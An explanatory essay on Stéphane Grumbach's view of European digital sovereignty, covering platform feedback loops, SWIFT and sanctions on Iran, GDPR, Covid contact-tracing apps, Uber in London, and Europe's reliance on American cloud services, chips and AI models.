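# Stéphane Grumbach on European digital and AI sovereignty

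## Who Grumbach is and how he explains the power of platforms

Stéphane Grumbach is a French computer scientist who writes on the politics of data and digital platforms. He is a research director at Inria, the French public institute for research in digital science, and was still a senior scientist there in December 2025, when Roberto Zicari interviewed him for *Between Formal Systems and Belief Systems* (2025). He took concurrent master's degrees in mathematics and Chinese studies, worked on database theory, and designed Biocompress, a DNA compression algorithm. After running Inria's international relations, he spent eight years in China, first as science counsellor at the French embassy in Beijing and then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he headed LIAMA, a Sino-European computing laboratory. He later directed IXXI, a complex systems institute in Lyon. He is also a member of GEODE,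 a French research group on the geopolitics of data. GEODE's profile, *Stéphane Grumbach*, lists information asymmetries and competition between the United States and China among his subjects.

Grumbach wrote in *Être chercheur dans les turbulences de la société contemporaine* (2021) that one question at the centre of his work is why Europe is so weak in digital technology. He answers that Europe depends on American platforms and that law cannot make up for the lack of European ones. This places him in the debate on digital sovereignty, which is the ability of a state or group of states to decide who runs the data, technology and digital services it relies on, and how. His main texts on Europe date from 2013 to 2022 and deal with data and platforms. In the 2025 interview he talks about generative AI, but mostly about how students and researchers will learn to work with it, and not about Europe's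 dependence.

### Intermediation and the feedback loop

Grumbach (2017), in *Digital Platforms*, bases his explanation of platforms on intermediation, the very old activity of connecting people with each other or with the goods and services they seek. Banks, shops, libraries, travel agencies and post offices all do it. An intermediary needs information above all, because it has to know who offers what and who wants it, and the more it knows about both sides, the better the match. A digital platform is a service that does this by processing data, usually without producing the goods or services that its users exchange. The company that runs it does not need to own taxis or hotels, or have staff in the places where it operates.

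Computers could simply have made the old intermediaries more efficient. Grumbach thinks that something else happened, because the data and the service feed each other:

1. A company collects data that other people have produced. A search engine starts from web pages, a social network from personal data.
2. The company analyses the data and builds a service on them.
3. People use the service, and their use leaves traces, which are new data.
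4. The company uses the traces to improve the service, to fit it to each user and to launch further services, such as statistics on what people search for.
5. The better service, at the same price, attracts more users, who leave more traces.

Grumbach also calls this feedback loop a "snowball effect". In its second branch, a platform with many users attracts outside firms that want to reach them, and what those firms offer attracts more users. He uses this to explain the fall of Nokia and BlackBerry, which once dominated the mobile phone market. In his account, they lost it to Apple and Android because outside developers kept adding to the rival phones, not because the rivals had better technology.

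An invented example shows how a small lead can grow. Two ride services, A and B, share 100,000 passengers in a city, 55,000 to 45,000. Every passenger chooses again each year, and each service's share is proportional to its appeal. More passengers give a service better data and attract more drivers. If its appeal therefore grows with the square of its passenger numbers, the ratio in the first year is 55² to 45², or 3,025 to 2,025, and A's share rises from 55% to about 60%. The first column of figures below continues this calculation, and the other two use weaker assumptions about how much extra passengers add to a service's appeal.

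| Year | A's share if appeal grows with the square of its passengers | A's share if appeal grows in proportion to its passengers | A's share if appeal grows with the square root of its passengers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 2 | 69% | 55% | 51% |
| 3 | 83% | 55% | 51% |
| 4 | 96% | 55% | 50% |

The loop is present in all three columns, since more users always make the service better, but only the first ends with one dominant service. In the second, A keeps its lead without adding to it, and in the third, the lead gradually disappears. The loop therefore produces a monopoly only if the gain from extra users is large enough. Grumbach assumes that it is. He speaks of "increasing returns" and observes that in almost every sector with digital platforms, one platform has far more users than its competitors.

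However, he does not measure the returns. His figures show only size. In the third quarter of 2017, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent, Alibaba and Facebook had replaced oil companies among the world's ten most valuable corporations. The loop could explain this, but these firms could also have had more capital than anyone else and bought their rivals. The invented example also makes each passenger pick one service, while real passengers and drivers can keep two ride apps on the same phone. Dominance should be harder to hold where switching is that easy. The loop is a plausible reason for concentration, and probably a strong one in search, where every query adds to the company's data. Its strength elsewhere has to be assessed sector by sector.

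### How older firms and public bodies lose their users

A growing platform takes its users from existing firms and public bodies. Grumbach calls this disintermediation. The platform comes between an organization and the people it serves, and the organization loses its direct link with them. A firm may go on producing exactly what it did before, but the platform now knows its customers and the firm no longer does.

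Grumbach gives two reasons why platforms can come between older firms and their customers. First, they sell what the customer wants, whoever produces it. A traveller wants to reach a certain place at a certain time, and a platform can offer the trip by either train or plane. Second, they give customers tools that the older firms did not, such as personal recommendations and ratings. The ratings serve as a certificate of quality issued by users.

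Taxis are his standard case. He thinks Uber benefited from the weaknesses of the taxi trade. Cities had kept taxis scarce, service was mediocre, and a driver needed a licence that he prices at about €300,000 in Paris and $1 million in New York. Customers paid for the licence through their fares, and Uber removed that cost. This explains well why taxi firms were among the first to suffer, but the explanation depends on regulation as much as on data. A rival with no feedback loop could also have undercut taxis if it had been able to operate without the licence.

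"Platforms Vs. States", an essay by Grumbach and Caroline Zanin in Glasze, Cattaruzza and colleagues' *Contested Spatialities of Digital Sovereignty* (2023), describes how Uber expanded from rides to courier services, food delivery and online shopping. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it also offered free rides to people going to be vaccinated. Grumbach and Zanin take the vaccine rides as a sign that platforms are gradually disintermediating public administrations as well. The example is weak, since Uber was driving people to a vaccination campaign that governments had organised, but it does show that a company with millions of users can quickly add a public task to its service.

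Grumbach's wider argument about the state is more persuasive than that example. Schools, hospitals and tax offices are intermediaries too, connecting students with teachers, patients with carers and taxpayers with the state. A platform can raise billions and recruit worldwide, while administrations are cutting their budgets and put much of their effort into checking that they act within the law. A traditional multinational enters a country by negotiating with its authorities and complying with its rules, whereas a platform reaches citizens directly, and much of the population already uses it by the time the authorities object. Grumbach adds that platforms resemble public services in some ways, since they operate continuously and offer equal access, but private companies run them for profit and from a distance.

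None of this removes a government's legal powers. A tax office can still tax people who file their returns through an app, but it can lose direct contact with them and the information that contact used to bring.

### What a platform knows about a territory

That information worries Grumbach most. He points out that modern government developed alongside statistics. The state used censuses and surveys to learn how long people lived and how many were out of work, and then tried to change those numbers. For two centuries no one else had comparable knowledge of a population. Grumbach thinks this is ending, and that companies with no physical presence in a territory now gather more information about what people do there than the local authorities have.

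He gives three examples. Through phones running Android and iOS, Google and Apple have more location sensors, and more computing power to predict traffic, than any administration. Online maps combine streets with pictures and data on business and transport, and their owners update them faster than governments can. Online shops can produce economic statistics in real time, as Alibaba does for China, while official statistics are slow and expensive to collect.

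The exchange is also lopsided. In 2013 the G8 governments signed a charter that made public data open by default, with exceptions for national security, privacy and intellectual property. The companies keep most of their own data closed, for commercial and sometimes ethical reasons. A platform can therefore combine public data with its own, while a city council usually has no access to the platform's data.

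The claim is strongest on speed. A traffic department that counts cars at a few junctions cannot measure traffic as quickly as a platform that collects data from millions of moving phones. The claim is weaker on completeness, because a census tries to count everybody, including people without a smartphone, while a shopping site records only what people buy on it.

Michel Volle had already raised a version of this problem in 2013, in response to "Les données, puissance du futur" (data, the power of the future), an article Grumbach and Stéphane Frénot published in *Le Monde* on 7 January. By Volle's account in *How to use Big Data*, published that April, the two men described data as "a resource little different from commodities such as coal and iron ore". He objected that they used "data" and "information" too loosely. Coal exists whether or not anyone is looking for it, but data, Volle wrote,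 are selective observations, because somebody first decides what to observe and under which concepts. They become information only when a person interprets them and is then able to act. Interpretation requires a theory of cause and effect, because even the best data analysis finds only correlations. For intelligence agencies, in his view, interpreting a few well-chosen facts is worth more than collecting a great many. He still agreed that data are a resource for those who know how to use them, and therefore worth fighting over.

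Grumbach's account of the feedback loop withstands most of this criticism. A ride service has to predict which driver will accept which passenger, but it doesn't need to know why. If the prediction is bad, the passenger cancels, and the service gains another observation. Correlations are often good enough for matching when a company can test them continuously on live users. By 2017 Grumbach was also saying that an intermediary needs high-quality analysis as well as a large quantity of knowledge, which partly answers Volle's objection.

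Volle's point does apply to the claim that more data leads to a better service. If a few good observations are more useful than many mediocre ones, each additional user may add less than the one before, and the right-hand column of the table becomes the better guide. His point is a stronger objection to the claim about territories. An analyst who wants to judge the state of an economy from one website's sales has to know who does not shop there and why, which the sales data do not show. Statistical offices have long experience with that kind of question. A company may well have more data than they do, and more recent data, and still understand the country less well.

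### Four dimensions of sovereignty

If companies can hold this much information about a country and stand between its citizens and the services they use, control of the land is no longer enough to make a state sovereign. Grumbach and Zanin describe sovereignty in the digital era as having four dimensions. The familiar territorial dimension includes where data are physically stored. The technological dimension is control of the infrastructure. The legal dimension covers extraterritorial law, which a state applies to people, companies or data outside its borders, and the pressure that platforms put on rules, as Uber has done with labour law. The fourth dimension is soft power, or influence over opinion, which concerns who shapes the news that people in a territory see and what they take to be true.

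Different states can have power over different dimensions of the same service. Suppose an American company runs a data centre near Paris that stores a French hospital's records. The territory is French, but the technology is under American control, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 can oblige the company to give American authorities data it controls, wherever the servers are. Keeping the servers in France therefore settles the question of territory, but not those of technology and law. If the service were a news feed, influence over opinion would also matter.

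Grumbach and Zanin illustrate each dimension but do not propose a way to measure it or say how a state should trade one against another. Not everyone accepts that sovereignty is something a state has more or less of. In their introduction to the same collection, Glasze and colleagues follow earlier scholars in treating it as a political concept, or even a myth, that guides and justifies what governments do. The two views are partly compatible, since a minister can use the word to justify a subsidy and the country may still be unable to replace a foreign service if its owner switches it off. Grumbach and Zanin are interested in this practical dependence. They class states as fully sovereign, balanced or dependent, according to how far each controls its own digital infrastructure, technology and content, and they class the nations of Europe as dependent.

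## Why Grumbach calls Europe dependent: SWIFT and access to AI models

Grumbach had judged Europe dependent long before his essay with Zanin. *The stakes of Big Data in the IT industry*, a paper he dates to 2013, compares regions by who runs their most popular web services. A handful of corporations, almost all American, ran these services. Europe relied on them and had few alternatives of its own. Asia was more varied. Japan had developed strong systems, Korea relied equally on Korean, Chinese and American ones, and China had built an industry second only to that of the United States.

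Grumbach thought the nationality of these companies mattered because of the data their services collect. If one region's companies collect most of the data, that region can learn far more about the others than they can learn about it. He expected China to become the challenger because it already had its own industry and aimed to lead the world in this field.

In *La Chine au cœur de la société de l'information* (China at the heart of the information society), Grumbach (2014) named Google, Facebook, YouTube, Yahoo!, Wikipedia, Twitter and Amazon as the world's leading sites, all American. He wrote that Europeans and everyone else except the Chinese had come to terms with this dependence, though his earlier account of Japan and Korea does not support so broad a claim. He also counted northern Europe among the places where the information society was most developed, so he did not attribute Europe's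 weakness to low internet use. If the feedback loop works as he describes, heavy use makes the dependence worse, because European users supply the data that improve American services.

### Three classes of state

Grumbach's essay with Zanin, published online in 2022 in the collection by Glasze and colleagues, turns this comparison into a ranking with three classes. It describes each class's control at home and influence abroad.

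| Class | States named | Control at home | Influence abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully sovereign | United States, China | Essentially independent | Wide, from technical standards to surveillance and ideology |
| Balanced | Korea, Russia | Partly independent | Mostly regional |
| Dependent | European nations | Almost completely dependent on foreign platforms, technology and infrastructure | None mentioned |

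The essay concludes that European nations "enjoy no digital sovereignty". It gives no thresholds for its categories, so readers can't work out where a new country would go. It omits Japan, which the 2013 paper described as having strong systems. Russia is in the middle category because it has an almost complete set of platforms that were founded by Russians, are governed by Russian law, and also dominate digital networks in the post-Soviet countries. But another essay in the same collection describes the many difficulties Moscow has had in building a national internet and a domestic digital industry.

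The three criteria are infrastructure, technology and content, and content is the least clear. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026) describes Chinese policy as moving infrastructure onto Chinese territory, replacing foreign technology with domestic technology, and controlling content comprehensively. Grumbach and Zanin rank states by almost the same three things. A democracy would not want Chinese-style control of content, and the United States is in the top class without it. The criterion makes more sense if it means having one's own news and online services rather than the power to censor other people's.

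European institutions have since taken up the complaint. *Searching for European Alternatives* traces the official use of the idea to the European Commission's digital strategy of February 2020, which aimed to reduce Europe's dependency on other parts of the world. In July of that year, a European Parliament briefing defined digital sovereignty as Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, called the policy a failure and said that France and Europe were still massively dependent on technology from elsewhere.

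### How SWIFT became able to cut off a bank

Grumbach and Zanin use SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, to show what a foreign power can do to a dependent state. They take the example from Farrell and Newman (2019), who argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that states can use central points in global networks to watch and coerce others.

SWIFT carries messages and does not hold money. When a bank in Paris pays a bank in Mumbai, it sends the instructions in a SWIFT message, and the money then moves through accounts that banks hold with each other. A bank that loses its connection keeps its funds but can no longer send or receive instructions in the format nearly all other banks use. It must use slower, more awkward channels that many foreign banks will not use.

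Until the 1970s, banks sent these instructions by telegram and telex, over lines run by national telecommunications providers. The system was slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, was promoting its own protocol, and its rivals in Europe and America feared that one American company would control the world's financial traffic. In 1973 they founded SWIFT in Belgium as a cooperative of 239 banks in 15 countries. SWIFT therefore began partly to avoid the kind of dependence that Grumbach describes.

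Each bank that joined made the network more useful to the others, and joining soon became hard to avoid. By 2015 SWIFT linked more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories, and carried on average more than 32 million messages a day. The essay's figure of one million is far too low. Grumbach and Zanin compare this growth to Uber's. They describe the result as a hub with spokes, in which most actors depend on a few at the centre and feedback makes the arrangement increasingly hard to change.

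In their account, the United States used this position in 2012 to cut off Iran's main financial institutions, including its central bank, from international payments. They call this power "the capacity to disconnect" and say that it works at every scale, from nations to individuals. Their other examples are social networks' bans on elected politicians and the Afghan central bank's assets, which the United States had frozen and which President Biden moved to use in February 2022. The Afghan example fits badly because those assets were in the United States, and a government can seize money on its own soil without a digital platform.

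### Who ordered the disconnection?

The SWIFT example has a difficulty too, because SWIFT is a Belgian company and the legal order to cut off Iranian banks came from the EU. On 15 March 2012, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibited, with immediate effect, the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to Iranian persons and entities already under EU financial sanctions. Swift (2012) announced that it had to comply as a company under Belgian law, and that the Belgian Treasury had confirmed this. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". Two days later SWIFT disconnected only the Iranian banks on the EU's list, some 30 by the count in DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012).

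American pressure came first, however. In January 2012 the advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran began a campaign for SWIFT to drop Iran's banks. In February the US Senate Banking Committee unanimously approved sanctions against SWIFT if it did not end its ties with blacklisted Iranian banks. The EU gave the order to exclude Iran a month later, so it is incomplete to say that the United States excluded it. The EU had its own reasons to act, since it already had sanctions in force against Iran over the nuclear programme. Because Europe and the United States wanted the same result, the episode cannot show which of them controlled SWIFT.

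The United States and Europe disagreed in 2018, which makes that year a much better test of Europe's dependence. Most Iranian banks had reconnected to SWIFT in February 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement, while the European governments stayed in it and wanted trade to continue. Farrell and Newman note that many of the new American penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States. The penalties worked because those firms needed the American financial system. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that America was not the world's "economic policeman".

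The United States threatened SWIFT directly. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, asked whether defying the United States was "worth the risk", as an opinion article in Business Standard reported, and Senator Ted Cruz proposed a law to punish SWIFT's member banks. According to the American politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, at first opposed sanctioning SWIFT but lost the argument. On 2 November he made clear that SWIFT would face sanctions if it served the Iranian banks on the US sanctions list. Within days SWIFT suspended several of them, this time without an order from the EU.

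France, Germany and the United Kingdom then set up INSTEX, a company in Paris meant to handle trade with Iran without dollars or SWIFT. Hardly anyone used it, and its owners closed it in 2023. This supports Grumbach's view that a central network is hard to replace, although most European firms would probably have avoided Iran anyway for fear of losing their American business.

SWIFT's location did give Europe some power. The EU could order a disconnection, as it did in 2012 and again for a number of Russian banks in 2022. But it could not guarantee that a bank stayed connected when Washington objected, because any government with enough leverage over SWIFT can have a bank removed.

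Location mattered more for data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury and the CIA obtained access to records of SWIFT messages, and newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. The Belgian government said it broke Belgian and European privacy law. SWIFT had been copying European messages to its data centre in Virginia, but stopped in 2009 when it opened a third centre in Switzerland. The US then needed an agreement with the EU to get this information, and in February 2010 the European Parliament rejected the first version by 378 votes to 196. Moving the data didn't end American access, but it gave elected Europeans a say in the terms. A state with no digital sovereignty could not have done that, so the essay's label is too absolute. Its example, once corrected, does support the slightly different conclusion that a platform on European soil still leaves Europe exposed if its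 users cannot do without the United States.

### AI models, chips and cloud services

Grumbach's book *L'empire des algorithmes* (The Empire of Algorithms) appeared in May 2022, six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. His remarks on generative AI in the December 2025 interview are not about Europe's dependence. Applying the three classes to AI therefore tests them, and the results are not Grumbach's view.

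At first sight the classes fit well. In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models. Chinese developers are some months behind but lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Grumbach's 2013 forecast about China has held up.

Europe is behind both. *European Startups and Generative AI* (Le Picard, 2025), a study from the French international relations institute Ifri, describes American dominance at every stage: the models, the cloud services that run them, the channels through which they reach customers, and open source. Le Picard has a stake in the subject, having co-founded an image-generation start-up. The claim about open source is also out of date, because the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. The claim about the cloud still holds, since European companies that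 rent computing power on a large scale usually rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

Europe's best-known AI developer is Mistral, a French company. L'Opinion put its value at €11.7 billion after an investment by ASML, a Dutch firm that makes machines for printing chips. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, denied that he had chosen Mistral for the sake of sovereignty. In May 2026 Mistral announced a partnership with Airbus. Mistral's customers get their model from a European supplier, but the company depends on American chips. Its head, Arthur Mensch, says that 80% of Europe's technology comes from across the Atlantic. He has a commercial interest in that figure because he sells an alternative to those imports, but Europe clearly depends on American technology.

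The classes work less well for chips. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC needs machines that it can buy only from the Dutch company ASML. The United States could not quickly replace TSMC or ASML, so it is hardly "essentially independent" here. China is even less independent, because Washington has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. Europe has an indispensable supplier in ASML but is weak nearly everywhere else in the chain. Even ASML is in a position similar to SWIFT's, since the Dutch government has limited its sales to China under American pressure.

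### When a company decides who gets a model

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of its skill at hacking. It gave the model to organizations it chose, so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. The research group Epoch AI reported in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much the model improved finding flaws in practice.

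Anthropic, an American company, chose which European organizations, if any, received the model. A European bank or hospital that it had not chosen could not test its own systems with the model, while organizations on the list could. A European government could ask Anthropic for access, but had no comparable domestic model to offer instead. This resembles the capacity to disconnect, except that the excluded organizations had never had access.

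The case is only limited evidence of dependence between nations, because Anthropic also left out most American organizations and gave security, not foreign policy, as its reason. An American firm that was not on the list depended on the company's decision as much as a European one did, but the US government could do more about it. It can pass laws that bind Anthropic at home, while the EU can regulate what the company sells in Europe but would find it hard to make it sell there. The restriction was also short, since on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months without access matters a great deal for defending a network, but very little for tasks such as drafting letters.

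### Do open-weight models make Europe less dependent?

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses an AI model to summarise patients' records. If it accesses an American model over the internet, the provider can raise the price, change the model or end the service, and an American law or sanction could force it to do so. If the hospital instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, nobody can take that copy back, and it will keep working even if the developer goes bankrupt or falls under sanctions.

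Open weights also interrupt the feedback loop, because the hospital's questions and corrections stay within the hospital and the developer learns nothing from them. The developer also does not come between the hospital and its patients. For Grumbach, a platform's power comes from standing between people and collecting the traces they leave, so a downloaded model is a substantial exception to his account. This applies to a Chinese model as much as to one from Mistral, which also publishes the weights of many of its models.

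However, the hospital still depends on others for its next model. A developer that publishes its weights this year may keep them private next year, and the old copy will slowly fall behind. The hospital also needs chips, which come from abroad, and staff who can maintain the system. Many hospitals would instead rent computing power, probably from an American cloud company, which would bring back part of the original problem. The developer's choices also remain in the model. Chinese developers work under Chinese rules on political content, which hardly matters for a patient's record but would matter for a news service.

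The protection open weights give therefore depends on the task. A model some months behind the best is good enough for routine work, so a European user can be fairly independent of any single supplier. But that delay may be decisive when defending software against an attacker who has the newest model, and a downloaded model would not have replaced Mythos in April 2026.

In 2013 Grumbach described Korea as relying equally on Korean, Chinese and American systems, and in 2022 he and Zanin placed it in the balanced class. A European company choosing a model in late 2026 can also pick from domestic, Chinese and American suppliers. But Europe does not rely on the three equally, and it gets most of its cloud services and chips from abroad, so "dependent" is still the better label for AI as a whole. For models alone, a European organization that can run an open-weight model on its own machines is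 already closer to the balanced class.

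## Why Grumbach thinks law is not enough: GDPR, contact tracing and Uber in London

Europe's dependence on foreign services would matter less if European governments could control those services by law. The EU has tried to do this, most famously with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its personal data law, which has applied since May 2018. Grumbach thinks such laws leave the dependence in place.

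Grumbach argues that platforms reach citizens before the authorities react, so a government that objects has to take away something its voters already use, which he called "somewhat politically risky" in 2017. Europe also has no major platform of its own, so its rules apply mostly to foreign companies. He expected regulation to be very different if the platforms were European, but did not explain why. One likely reason is that a government has more influence over a company whose owners, engineers and main offices are on its own territory. Finally, a law can forbid a practice but cannot create a service. Grumbach borrows the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law" to say that software increasingly sets the rules people live by. He warned that Europe would have little part in setting those rules if it did not control the platforms emerging in health, education and energy.

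In their essay for the collection by Glasze and colleagues, Grumbach and Zanin wrote that GDPR shows how unusual Europe's position is, because it is "guided more by a legal than a political approach". They do not define "political", but judging by Grumbach's 2017 paper, it probably means deciding which services Europe should run for itself. They consider GDPR insufficient rather than useless, and neither text proposes repealing it. But they contrast law and politics too sharply. Julien Nocetti (2021), in *L’Europe reste-t-elle une « colonie numérique » des États-Unis ?*, reads GDPR as both a political and a regulatory attempt to loosen Europe's dependence on the United States.

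Grumbach was more dismissive of the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask a company to delete data about them or remove links to it. In 2017 he listed it among rules that are "difficult to maintain in the digital era". So far he has been about half right. Google has removed millions of search results since the EU's Court of Justice recognised the right in 2014, but in 2019 the court ruled that Google did not have to remove them worldwide.

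AI models make such rights harder to apply, because a developer cannot delete information about one person from a trained model as easily as a link. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 13* (2026) records an example that Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the privacy group noyb, gave French members of parliament in March 2026. OpenAI's chatbot had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of his children. GDPR gives people the right to have false data corrected, but OpenAI replied that it had no technical means of correcting it.

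### What London obtained from Uber

Grumbach uses Uber in London as his example of the political risk. In September 2017 Transport for London, the city's transport authority, refused to renew the company's licence. Grumbach calls this a ban and reports Uber's claim that 3.5 million people had used its app in the previous three months. A petition against the decision drew 850,000 signatures, about a quarter of the number of users Uber claimed, though signers didn't have to be Uber customers.

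The example fits his argument less well than he suggests. Transport for London had licensed Uber in 2012, so the company did not arrive before the authorities could react. Its cars did not disappear in 2017 either, because it could keep operating while it appealed. Transport for London objected to how Uber reported serious crimes and checked its drivers' health and backgrounds, and to Greyball, software that could keep officials from using the app to inspect the service.

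In June 2018 a court gave Uber a licence for only 15 months. By then the company had accepted that the refusal was right, begun to report alleged crimes directly to the police, limited drivers' hours and appointed independent directors. Transport for London refused a new licence in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber tightened its identity checks, and a court granted it an 18-month licence in September 2020. In March 2022 the authority itself granted a 30-month licence.

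Employment law also changed Uber. In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers, and the company then promised a minimum wage, holiday pay and pensions to more than 70,000 British drivers. Grumbach and Zanin cite Uber as a company that puts pressure on labour law, but in this case Uber had to comply with it.

Uber's popularity may well have helped it stay in London, as Grumbach would expect, but it did not protect the company from expensive changes. The case better supports his claim that regulation does not create a homegrown service. After almost five years of dispute, an American company still ran the app and held the data. Rivals such as Estonia's Bolt had also entered the city, but Transport for London set its conditions for Uber to improve safety, not to help competitors. London had an unusually strong legal position because private-hire services there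 need a licence. A search engine does not, so its regulator usually has to investigate and fine it after the fact.

### How Apple and Google came to run Europe's contact tracing

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, governments wanted phones to warn people who had been close to someone infected. In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a shared system for this, which they built into their phones' operating systems. Health authorities wrote their own apps on top of it. It worked as follows:

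1. Each phone created random keys and used them to generate short codes, which it broadcast over Bluetooth and changed every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. Phones nearby stored the codes they received, with the signal strength as a rough measure of distance.
3. A user who tested positive could upload the keys from recent days to a server run by the health authority.
4. Every other phone downloaded those keys, recreated the codes and compared them with its own list. If it found a long enough, close enough contact, it warned its owner.

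The comparison took place on the phone, so neither the government nor the two companies obtained a list of who had met whom. Hundreds of scientists had called for this kind of decentralised design, and a group of mostly European researchers had published a very similar one, DP-3T, a week before the announcement.

France chose a different design. Inria, the institute where Grumbach works, led the development of StopCovid, which the government released on 2 June 2020. When a StopCovid user tested positive, the phone sent a central server the codes it had collected from other phones, and the server determined which users to warn. The French government wanted the health authorities, not Apple and Google, to control the system. But iPhones restrict an ordinary app's use of Bluetooth when the app is not open on the screen. France asked Apple to lift the restriction, and Apple refused. StopCovid's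 developers found partial workarounds, but iPhones with locked screens could still fail to detect each other.

Britain had the same problem. Its first app was also centralised, and in tests it detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. The government dropped it in June. Germany had already switched to the Apple and Google system in April, partly because of privacy objections. Most of Europe did the same, and from October 2020 an EU server allowed many national apps to exchange warnings across borders. StopCovid could not join because its design was different.

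In its first three weeks, 1.9 million people downloaded StopCovid and 460,000 of them removed it. Only 68 users reported a positive test, and the app sent 14 warnings. This was partly because few people in France had the virus that June, but low uptake was also a serious problem, because both people in an encounter need the app. By October, StopCovid had about 2.6 million downloads in a country of 67 million, or 4% of the population. If users mixed evenly with everyone else, both people had the app in about one encounter in 660. Germany's app had about 18 million downloads among 83 million people, or 22%, which gives about one encounter in 21. The real rates were lower in both countries, because not everyone who downloaded an app kept it running.

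Technical limits explain only part of the difference. Some people in France distrusted a central government server, and Germany's app had a far more successful launch. The French government replaced StopCovid with TousAntiCovid that October but kept the central design. The new app reached tens of millions of downloads, helped greatly by a later feature that let people show their vaccination certificates.

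### Was Europe a "digital colony"?

Grumbach and Zanin take the widespread use of Apple's and Google's system as a sign that Europe is a "digital colony". The phrase comes from Catherine Morin-Desailly, a French senator who wrote a report on the subject in March 2013, three months before Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. According to Nocetti, she blamed the power of American platforms and the reach of American law, but also weaknesses inside Europe, such as a fragmented digital market and too little money for start-ups. Her report was a warning, with a question mark at the end of its title, whereas Grumbach and Zanin treat it as a fact that Europe is a colony.

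The contact-tracing case supports them on one important point, because Apple and Google decided what elected governments could do with their citizens' phones. European researchers could design a contact-tracing system and European governments could pay for one, but none of them could make it work properly on an iPhone without Apple.

In other respects "colony" is misleading, because it implies that somebody is extracting wealth or data, and this system gave Apple and Google no record of people's contacts. It protected users from their own governments better than StopCovid did, which is one reason governments adopted it. Law may also be able to do more now than in 2020. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 obliges Apple to let other developers use many of the iPhone functions that its own products use, a rule no European government could rely on when France made its request.

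### How American law reaches data in Europe

Police normally need another country's help to obtain evidence stored there. Microsoft relied on this principle when it refused to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland. Congress settled the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, before the Supreme Court could decide it. Aude Géry and Florian Nicolai explain in the collection by Glasze and colleagues that the act can reach servers abroad because it depends on the nationality of the company, including its subsidiaries, not on where the data is stored. Géry and Nicolai accept nationality as a valid basis for jurisdiction, but find the American interpretation so broad that its legality is questionable.

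GDPR does not stop an American court from issuing such an order. Under GDPR, companies may not obey an order merely because a foreign court issued it, and the order should generally rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. An American company that stores a French patient's records may therefore have to choose between breaking European law and defying an American court. Nocetti notes that the act largely formalised an existing practice and is an essential tool for investigators. Investigators need a legal order in a particular case, so they cannot use the act to collect everything. American intelligence agencies have wider powers under a different law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Schrems told the Assemblée nationale that under this section no judge reviews the surveillance of an individual European.

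Europe makes similar claims. Géry and Nicolai describe an EU proposal that would let prosecutors demand electronic evidence directly from service providers. The EU adopted it in 2023, and it has applied since August 2026. But few Americans keep their records with European companies, so the two sides are not equally exposed.

Schrems's own lawsuit supports Grumbach's argument better than contact tracing does. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement under which companies sent personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans sufficiently. Marie-Laure Denis, president of the French data protection authority CNIL, described the result in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026). She said French companies and public bodies discovered how heavily they relied on American services for storage, security and office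 software, and that European alternatives either did not exist or were weaker and sometimes more expensive. She also cited a study finding that 80% of French spending on cloud software and services goes to American suppliers. The court had enforced the law, but many organizations had no good European service to switch to. The EU adopted a new arrangement for transfers in 2023.

CNIL consistently held that a European company should host France's national health data platform, for example, but in April 2026 the data were still on Microsoft's servers. The Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights group, challenged the arrangement without success, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2026). The French government has now decided to move the data to a French provider. Where no such provider exists, encryption offers some protection because an American company without the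 keys can hand over only unreadable data, but the customer still depends on that company's technology.

### GDPR's influence and its fines

Denis called GDPR a tool of "normative sovereignty", meaning control through rules. GDPR is also extraterritorial, since it applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Brazil's data protection law follows it closely, and Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide in 2018. Europe therefore has a good deal of power in the legal dimension of sovereignty, and Grumbach and Zanin's label of "dependent" does not reflect this.

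Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Denis put the total so far at 10,000 penalties worth €6.5 billion. These are some of the largest and most relevant:

| Company | Fine | Authority and year | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | €746 million | Luxembourg, 2021 | Use of personal data for targeted advertising |
| Meta | €1.2 billion | Ireland, 2023 | Transfers of users' data to the United States |
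| Uber | €290 million | Netherlands, 2024 | Transfers of drivers' data to the United States |
| TikTok | €530 million | Ireland, 2025 | Transfers of users' data to China |

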